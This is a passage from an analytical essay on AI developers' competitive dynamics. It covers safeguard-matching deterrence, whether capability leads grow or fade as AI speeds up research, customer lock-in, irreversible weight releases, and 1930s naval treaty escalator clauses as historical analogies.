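The cancellation depends on assuming that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If both might wait, each must compare deploying with joint restraint, and the added danger counts in full. Tan's result therefore shows how developers could get trapped in a race, but it does not show that joint restraint is unstable. Katzke and Futerman give an example of the same trap. A state that sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence will still build it if it sees a 20% chance that a rival will build one otherwise, and considers that outcome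 as bad as losing control.

In the worked example too, once the rival has relaxed its safeguards, a developer that quickly follows raises its chance of winning from 30% to 50%. If following adds no further risk, the developer does better by following at any level of danger. Shared danger can therefore remove the temptation to relax first but leave the fear of being left behind, which a promise to hold back could still ease.

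A rival's promise to keep its safeguards, even if sincere, may not reassure a developer that considers those safeguards inadequate. Tan shows that if a developer believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to deploy first, and this reason becomes stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Two rival developers can each believe that their own AI would be the safer one.

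Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. That pressure evidently doesn't prevent every unilateral delay, since Anthropic has postponed a pre-training run without waiting for its competitors. But it committed to only a short delay, which limited how far it could fall behind if nobody followed.

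## Whether a capability lead grows or fades

A developer that starts a training run seven months late may stay seven months behind, fall further back or catch up, and its promise to match a rival's weaker safeguards deters much better if it catches up. A better model helps its developer build the next one sooner by writing code and running experiments, and it earns money to buy more computing power. But rivals read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, train their own models on its models' outputs, or steal the models. So far they have usually caught up within months. However, evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger in 2026, and some of the leads that matter most are now invisible to outsiders.

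### Growth against catch-up

Suppose that a lead feeds on itself and grows at a rate of c a year, while rivals' catching up closes it at a rate of k. A gap that starts at G is then

G × exp[(c − k) × t]

after t years. If k − c is 1, the gap halves in about 8 months, so a seven-month lead shrinks to three and a half. If c − k is 0.5, the gap doubles in about 17 months, and the same lead grows to fourteen.

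At a growth rate of 0.5, a leader that is seven months ahead would gain another three and a half months a year. It could do this if its research ran only 29% faster than the follower's. This calculation leaves out the catch-up rate, so the leader would need a larger advantage to widen the gap in practice.

Imitation also has a limit, because a follower can copy only what the leader has already done. If the follower makes no discoveries of its own and the leader advances at a steady pace, the gap settles at 1/k years, where k is the follower's copying rate. A steady gap of seven months would imply a rate of 1.7. If half the follower's progress came from its own research, a rate of about 0.9 would maintain the same gap. A follower can therefore be copying a lot even when the gap is steady, and the gap would widen if the copying stopped.

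### What seven months are worth

A lead that stays constant in months becomes a larger gap in capability when everyone speeds up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version that includes unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on Anthropic's version at 29 points a year. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At the new pace, a seven-month lead is a gap of about 17 points, up from about 9 at the old pace.

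*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for o3, a later model trained to reason at length before answering. If the two versions of the index are comparable, a seven-month lead now amounts to most of that 22-point gap.

Confirming that a rival has relaxed a safeguard, or getting a board to approve a response, takes about as long whether research is fast or slow. Such delays leave the responding developer further behind in capability as progress accelerates. But a lead that consists of a few unpublished ideas does not stay constant in months, because a follower whose own research has doubled in speed will probably find the same ideas in half the time.

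### What the developers report

Both leading developers have published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat too high. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower estimate, that AI tools at OpenAI and Anthropic were equivalent to engineers working 1.4 times as fast at the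 start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast later.

The most striking results come from tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

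Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test included only poor choices by researchers, it shows improvement between models but not that they have better judgment than people.

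By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI (2026) warns in *Research acceleration* that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

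These agents also need computing power. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. A company that earns more from its models can pay for more of this work, which is one way revenue can help create a research lead.

### How much faster progress has become

More code and more experiments do not automatically mean faster progress. METR tried to measure progress itself by sending a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

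That conclusion is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the estimate of 1.9. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which counts against the idea that a richer company was simply buying its way ahead. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

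Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are some evidence that rivals could use Anthropic's methods to catch up, since it would otherwise have little reason to hide them.

The main competing explanation is that Anthropic sped up because of a change OpenAI had already made. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If AI research assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, one might expect some developer to have sped up twice, but these two each seem to have sped up once. Epoch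 AI likewise found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as their predecessors.

On this account, what looks like compounding at Anthropic is partly the fading of a lead that OpenAI gained about a year earlier. dprkay offers a compromise, in which capability jumped with the Mythos models and then grew about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which is consistent with either account. Both accounts allow that AI is speeding up research now, but they make it risky to project the doubling forward as if it came entirely from a self-reinforcing loop.

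### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. Before a model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Researchers score these predictions by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions.

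overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right token (a geometric average) rose from 40% to 47%, so small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability.

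*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast.

A more ordinary explanation than compounding is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's gains came mostly from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line will flatten once the backlog is used up. gw does not claim to know this happened, only that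 any other explanation has to be better. Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

General measures of capability do not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text while they work on a problem. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores differed by 22 points. A developer could therefore have a clear lead on loss but none in what its models can do.

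### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Researchers use economic models of automated research to study whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI has taken over AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips do more research, but the easy discoveries run out. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

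If that number is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If it is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. Eth and Davidson judged from past data that the number was more likely than not above 1. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

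Critics reply that automated AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a company had a million of them but no spare computing power, they would wait a long time to run their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to test whether research labour can replace computing power. One version of their analysis suggested that it largely can, and another that it hardly can at all. The data were too sparse to show which was right.

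METR's work at Anthropic is more recent and closer to the subject. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic considers a stall possible but unlikely. It suggests that progress might stall if scaling up today's methods can't produce good research judgment, or if chips and electricity run short.

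Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not necessarily widen anyone's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its next generation, and that this is starting to happen across the industry. If every developer's AI is equally good at research, they all speed up together. A lead compounds only if the leader's research speeds up more than its rivals' does, most plausibly because the leader uses a model that they do not have.

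### How quickly rivals have caught up

Epoch AI's measurements of earlier gaps mostly show leads of several months. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. These averages, which come from separate analyses, are hard to reconcile because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Both describe public releases, and neither gap had closed permanently.

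The leading US developers are closer to each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the Epoch index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the pace of the previous two years, about 14 points a year, that lead was four months' worth of progress. By 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

| Capability | First to show it | Rival that matched it | Time between |
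|---|---|---|---|
| A publicly available reasoning model | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Breaking into a small simulated company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, released in September | 5 months at most |
| 169 on the Epoch index | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 10 weeks at most |
| 174 on the Epoch index | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November | 8 days |

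The second row is an inference from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in December that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a much harder network. An accidental advantage in the test setup helped it, but it could very likely break into the easier network too.

OpenAI cannot have built GPT-6.2 Astra in the eight days after it saw Fable 5.2, so the intervals in the table don't measure how long copying took. Both companies had been working for months on models that turned out to be about equally good. The tie is evidence that neither had a large lead to begin with, but it is little evidence of how fast a large lead would have closed.

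The size of a lead also depends on how it is measured. When Epoch graded the two models by hand on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A tie on an index may therefore hide a lead in AI research skills, which would make the lead grow.

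How easily a lead leaks depends on what it consists of. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Algorithms leak more easily than computing power because an employee who changes jobs can remember them. Data may be harder to take. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for frontier models and their private datasets, the model designs that a departing researcher can more easily pass on make up a smaller part of a lead than the data.

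### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these comparisons use release dates, which can be much later than the dates on which developers first had the capability. The gap between releases equals the real gap plus the follower's delay before release, minus the leader's, so it understates the lead whenever the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. For example, if a leader is seven months ahead but tests its model in-house for six months, while the follower releases after one, the releases are two months apart.

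Reasoning models show how much this can matter. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the company saw its first convincing results in mid-2023. The public saw a reasoning model over a year later, and DeepSeek followed four months after that. The real gap was somewhere between four months and about a year and a half. The longer figure, counted from OpenAI's first results, overstates DeepSeek's lag because an early result is not a finished model and DeepSeek must also have had something working before its release.

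Unreleased models matter in 2026 too. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model that is ahead of anything it has released. Public statements can also lag. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible.

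Developers do sometimes reveal how far they have progressed. Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), accepted that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve less than two weeks later. But companies measure loss on different data and split text into tokens differently, so outsiders cannot tell who is ahead just by comparing the curves.

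### When AI does the research

Past capability gaps date from a period when people did nearly all the research and could take what they knew to a competitor. Automated research may reduce how much knowledge spreads this way. A rival that hires the researcher who supervised a thousand experiments doesn't get the agents that ran them, and the researcher may not remember much of what the agents found. A leader that keeps its best model in-house also prevents rivals from training on that model's outputs.

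AI could also help followers catch up faster. A follower can use its own models to work out what the leader has probably done, and knowing that something is possible saves it from many dead ends. Theft would become more valuable, because anyone who stole the leader's best model and had the chips to run it could use it to automate their own research.

The growth-and-catch-up model gives a rough idea of how close the balance might be. Suppose AI has raised the leader's pace to 1.9 times the old rate, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Suppose also that a follower seven months behind has had half that increase, so it works at 1.45 times the old rate. The leader is then 31% faster and gains nearly four months a year, which makes c about 0.5. The seven-month lag of Chinese models implied a k between 0.9 and 1.7, depending on how much of their progress was their own.

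On those figures a lead still fades, as leads have so far. But both the follower's share of the acceleration and the assumption that AI caused all of it are guesses. The margin at the lower end is also small. If secrecy cut the catch-up rate from 0.9 to 0.4, or if a better in-house model doubled the leader's advantage, the same seven-month lead would start to grow.

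## Customers, data and released models that cannot be won back

A developer that skips a safeguard can often release its model sooner. Some of the customers it wins may stay after rivals have matched it, and their spending then adds to the lasting lead, A, which weakens deterrence. Market data from 2025 and 2026 show a lot of switching between AI developers, though some customers rarely move. Publishing a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, is a separate problem because nobody can take them back.

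### Why an early lead might last

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe two forces that keep customers with a supplier when products are incompatible. Switching costs are what a customer loses by moving, such as the time it takes to set up a new product. Network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it, so each customer's choice influences the next. Both let the supplier charge more later, so companies compete for customers early on with introductory offers and price wars. This competition offsets some of the later profit, but it gives every company a reason to hurry.

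*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a market can settle on one technology if each improves as more people adopt it. Customers arrive in random order, some leaning towards technology X and others towards Y. Suppose those who lean towards Y value it at 20 more than X, and each user makes a technology worth 1 more to the next customer. Once X is more than 20 users ahead, everyone chooses X. The winner may not be the better technology, and nobody can reliably predict which one will win.

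However, the company that gets ahead is not always the first to enter the market. The economist's own web page, *W. Brian Arthur*, gives the examples of Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista. Both winners entered later than these rivals.

### What a fading lead is worth

Suppose the first mover gains 10 percentage points of market share during the response lag, however long the lag is. After its rival matches it, the first mover loses a fixed fraction of the remaining gain each year. Each point is worth 0.2 a year, so all 10 are worth 2 a year. If the first mover kept them forever, its payoff after the response would be 3, the same as under joint restraint, and no response could deter it.

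A lead that fades at a continuous rate d is worth r/(r + d) times as much as a permanent one. A yearly loss of 10% means d = 0.105, and a yearly loss of 80% means d = 1.61. The table uses r = 0.5.

| What happens to the 10 points | Left after one year | Left after three years | Value kept | Longest lag at which matching deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first mover never wins them | 0 | 0 | 0% | 17 months |
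| It loses 80% a year | 2 | 0.1 | 24% | 14 months |
| It loses 10% a year | 9 | 7.3 | 83% | 4 months |
| It keeps them all | 10 | 10 | 100% | None |

Customers therefore weaken deterrence a great deal if they are loyal, but only a little if they leave quickly. The difference matters less in absolute terms if the contest will probably be short, because a developer then has little reason to care whether its customers would have stayed. At r = 2, the promise deters only if matching comes within about two months when the lead fades by 80% a year, or within nine days when it fades by 10%.

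### A growing market dilutes old customers

A lead in market share can shrink even if no customer leaves. Business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion a year in 2025 to $177 billion a year in September 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). If a developer had won 10% of the 2025 market and kept all those customers at the same level of spending, its share would have fallen to 1.9% by September 2026, a drop of about 80%.

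But about four fifths of the 2026 spending is new, so a first mover could have won much of it without taking customers from competitors. If those new customers later find it hard to leave, the first mover could keep them even after a rival matches its weaker safeguards, which would make the threat to match less of a deterrent.

Market growth may also be slowing. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by customers of Ramp, a business payments company, rose 1.65% in October. If that pace continued for a year, the market would grow by about 22%, and a 10-point market share held by loyal customers with flat spending would shrink only to 8.2 points. One month's figure from one payments company is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows how slower growth next year might preserve a lead that would have faded in last year's market.

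Both calculations assume that the customers' spending stays flat. If it grows as fast as everyone else's, their share of total spending does not shrink. The result also depends heavily on a few customers, because Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from this group.

### How fast market shares have moved

Businesses often buy AI through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to a model. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimates that Google's share of this spending fell by more than half in a year. Ramp tracks how many businesses pay each developer any amount, and Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives the figures for May. A third measure is traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to hundreds of models through one interface. *The Reaction of Financial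 Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by a Bank of Italy economist, estimates how much of that traffic goes to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of business API spending | 40% (2025) | 55% (2026) | Menlo Ventures |
| OpenAI's share | 27% (2025) | 31% (2026) | Menlo Ventures |
| Google's share | 21% (2025) | 9% (2026) | Menlo Ventures |
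| Businesses paying Anthropic | 41% (May 2026) | 44.8% (October 2026) | Begeek, Kharazian |
| Businesses paying OpenAI | 39% (May 2026) | 40.6% (October 2026) | Begeek, Kharazian |
| Businesses paying SpaceXAI | 4.1% (September 2026) | 6.3% (October 2026) | Kharazian |
| OpenRouter traffic to four US developers' closed models | 62% (January 2026) | 23% (July 2026) | Taboga |

The OpenRouter share fell by 63% in six months, faster than in the 80% example. But customers didn't leave those closed models. Traffic to them almost tripled over the same period, while traffic to other models grew faster. Much of the traffic that went elsewhere was also cheap. Menlo Ventures finds that open models handle 19% of business usage but account for only 4% of the spending. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers are probably among the least loyal.

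Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in API spending grew from 13 percentage points to 24. Either lock-in or better models could explain this, and market shares alone do not show which. The difference matters for deterrence because a customer who simply prefers a product would probably have chosen it even if the developer had kept its safeguards and released it later. Only customers who stay because switching is hard add to the advantage of releasing first, so stable market shares tend to overstate that advantage.

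### When AI is built into business software

Moving a business to another model can take real work. Taboga lists the tools, permissions and automated tests that the business's staff have set up around one developer's products, and the prompts tuned to a particular model's behaviour. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that businesses keep using some older open models after better versions appear, plausibly because they have already tested the old ones in their own software.

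OpenRouter's data suggest that the first model to handle a difficult task well keeps more of its users. *State of AI* (2026) reports that most groups of new users soon left, but about 40% of those who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active five months later. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a similar share of its June group. If users continued to leave at that rate, 89% would be gone within a year, but the study argues that the remaining users are much more settled, in which case fewer would leave.

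That figure also counts users as lost when they move to the same developer's next model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell but usage of competing models did not visibly change. Developers may therefore keep customers much longer than individual models do. They can still be overtaken. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

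Customers that already use several developers' models should find it easier to leave one of them. In Ramp's October data, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of all those buying AI. However, having two accounts is not the same as relying on two models:

- Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the businesses using Microsoft's Azure service used several models by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of these put more than 90% of their usage into one model.
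- *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month.

The most heavily used model is not always the hardest to replace. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes a small August survey about the software businesses use to run AI agents. Of the 75 businesses with OpenAI's platform, 52 had made it their main one, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. OpenAI might therefore keep some business customers better than its smaller share of API spending suggests.

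Large savings can overcome these obstacles. Taboga cites reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. When the response is to remove a filter, the rival offers customers a less annoying product rather than a far cheaper one, which may not be enough to justify rebuilding their software. The earlier filter example allowed a month for customers to return. That fits Fradkin's finding that use of a new model levels off within a few weeks, but a month could be much too short for businesses with elaborate setups.

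Long contracts delay customers' departure even if switching is otherwise easy. Suppose every customer the first mover has won is bound for two more years when the response arrives, then leaves the day the contract ends. At r = 0.5, the first mover keeps 63% of the value of a permanent lead. But API providers mostly charge by the amount of text processed, which does not itself commit customers to stay. Customers can also buy Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a long contract with one of these cloud companies may leave them free to change models.

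### Habits and stored conversations

ChatGPT reached a mass audience before its main competitors, and it is still the assistant most people rely on. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, conducted for the company Profound in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Yet 77% had used Gemini in the past month, compared with 86% for ChatGPT. Many people evidently know Gemini and still prefer ChatGPT, or at least haven't bothered to switch.

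About four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different assistants for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey of 170 active users, found that trying more than one was even more common. Its respondents had used 2.83 chat services on average, and only 17.6% had used just one. The paper interprets this as a sign of low switching costs.

Users might find it harder to switch assistants as assistants remember more about them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving an assistant after years of conversation means losing its knowledge of one's preferences and personal history. Leaving would be easier if people could take that history with them. The argument is theoretical, and it applies less to a lead of a few months, because new users would have had little time to build up a history.

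### Data from users

Every conversation gives a developer information about what people want and where its model fails. If that information improves the model and the better model attracts more users, a first mover could gain an advantage like the one in Arthur's theory. Taboga considers such data hard to replicate, but rivals can obtain some of it, since xAI's dealings with the coding company Cursor gave it data on how programmers work.

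The amount of data collected during a lag may soon matter little because usage is growing quickly. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 7.5 trillion tokens in January 2026 to 58 trillion in July. If it grew smoothly, it totalled about 640 trillion over those six months. At July's rate, the same amount would pass through in 11 weeks, so a responder that regained its usual share of users could make up six months of missed data in less than half that time. However, most of this traffic now comes from AI agents and may reveal less about what people want.

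Rivals can also train on the answers of the leader's model to try to copy what the leader has learned. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting some 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3, which scored close to the best US models when it came out in July. Either K3 depended on copied data, in which case rivals can gain some of the leader's data advantage from its model's answers, or a developer with far fewer customers can come close to the frontier without copying.

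Taboga doubts that copying works as well for long tasks. A copied model may not have learned to recover after it departs from the original's path. If it has a 1% chance of departing at each step, it will do so at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks. Developers can also hide their models' detailed reasoning from competitors. Taboga concludes that it is too early to say how durable the data advantage is.

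### Network effects and shared standards

Unlike a telephone, an AI assistant is useful even if nobody else has one. Any network effects are probably indirect, for example because software companies connect their products to the most popular assistant first. Even these effects do not seem strong enough to exclude smaller competitors. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main choice for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, even though it was the main assistant overall for only 7% of users.

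The first product can also set a standard that later ones have to follow. The economic history entry *path dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway if connecting lines share it. A standard creates a lasting lead only if competitors cannot use it. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, as an open standard, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Customers who switch still have to set up access and passwords again, which Taboga counts as a switching cost, but their tools can work with a competitor's models. OpenRouter's common interface further reduces the work of switching.

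### Released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore a filter or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy, run it without the original filters, and train it to behave differently. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that at least ten companies were hosting in late 2025. Even if all those companies agreed to stop hosting a model, private copies would remain.

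Releasing a model openly may give its developer only a brief commercial advantage, because other companies can sell access to the same model. Open models are about 90% cheaper than equally capable closed ones, according to Demirer and colleagues. The danger lasts longer, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so years later, long after better models have made it commercially unattractive.

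Suppose a release lowers each developer's payoff by 0.5 a year from then on because it adds to the risk of catastrophe. The first mover then gets 4.5 a year instead of 5 until the rival responds, and 0.5 instead of 1 afterwards. At r = 0.5, the longest lag at which matching deters rises from 17 months to nearly two years. The lasting harm therefore makes deterrence easier, but only if the first mover takes it into account. If it considers the release harmless, the limit remains 17 months.

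If deterrence fails, however, matching the rival's weaker safeguards can't restore the earlier position. Even if both developers then put all their safeguards back, they would get only 2.5 a year instead of 3. Players in Friedman and Oprea's experiment could resume full cooperation after a defection, but after a release, developers can return to restraint only for future models.

A release also makes the threat to match more believable, because the responder's own safeguards now prevent less harm. People whose requests its model refuses can use the released model instead. But carrying out the threat adds to the danger without removing the released model.

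Matching a release with another release is riskier still. Taboga describes the open models that OpenAI and other US companies published after DeepSeek's R1 as partly a competitive response. They were responding to openness, which does not show that any of them lowered a safeguard. But if a developer did publish dangerous weights because of a false report that a rival was about to do so, it could not take them back, whereas it could turn a disabled filter back on the same day.

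## Two historical cases of slow matching in arms restraint

No AI developer appears to have invoked a safeguard-matching clause yet, so real examples of slow matching have to come from another field, such as armaments, where governments have sometimes made their own restraint depend on a rival's. In the 1930s, Japan secretly built battleships much larger than Britain, France and the United States allowed themselves. The United States responded, but took more than five years to put its first battleship designed above the old size limit into service. In 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests after almost three years without any, and the United States responded with an underground test two weeks later.

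### The escalator clauses of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed the second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. Japan had withdrawn from the conference that January, and Italy did not sign. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, called their absence "regrettable but unavoidable" on behalf of the US delegation. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but its "escalator clauses" let the signatories exceed those limits if other countries did not observe them.

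Two of these clauses in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) mattered for battleships. The first automatically raised the gun limit from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington treaty, including Japan, had not agreed to 14 inches by 1 April 1937 at the latest. The second, Article 25, also covered tonnage and applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. Each signatory could then exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, consult them about keeping the departure small, and wait three months.

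Japan did not agree to the 14-inch limit, so under the gun clause the limit rose on a date everyone had known in advance, and no one needed evidence from Japanese shipyards. Even then, not every navy could use the higher limit. According to Military Wiki, the United States fitted 16-inch guns to ships it had designed to carry 14-inch guns and withstand 14-inch shells, while Britain kept 14-inch guns on its King George V class because it could not delay construction.

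Britain had hoped the prospect of escalation would restrain Japan. A telegram in the State Department's files describes a plan for the British ambassador in Tokyo to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch limit. He would also ask it to do nothing that would make others invoke the escalator clause and so "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

Japan had little reason to fear that outcome. It could not win a contest in numbers, because it had about 3.5% of the world's industrial production and the United States had 32%. But in secret testimony quoted by the US naval attaché in Tokyo in 1936 and reproduced by NavWeaps, Japan's navy minister expected that, once free of treaties, Japan could build ships suited to its own needs and gain an advantage that made equal numbers unnecessary. Matching deters only a rival that prefers joint restraint to joint relaxation, and Japan's navy apparently did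 not.

The navy could also expect some of its advantage to last. Yamato, the first of the new ships, was almost 128 feet wide, too wide for the Panama Canal's 110-foot locks. The United States could have built a ship that wide, but it could not have moved it quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

### Escalating without proof

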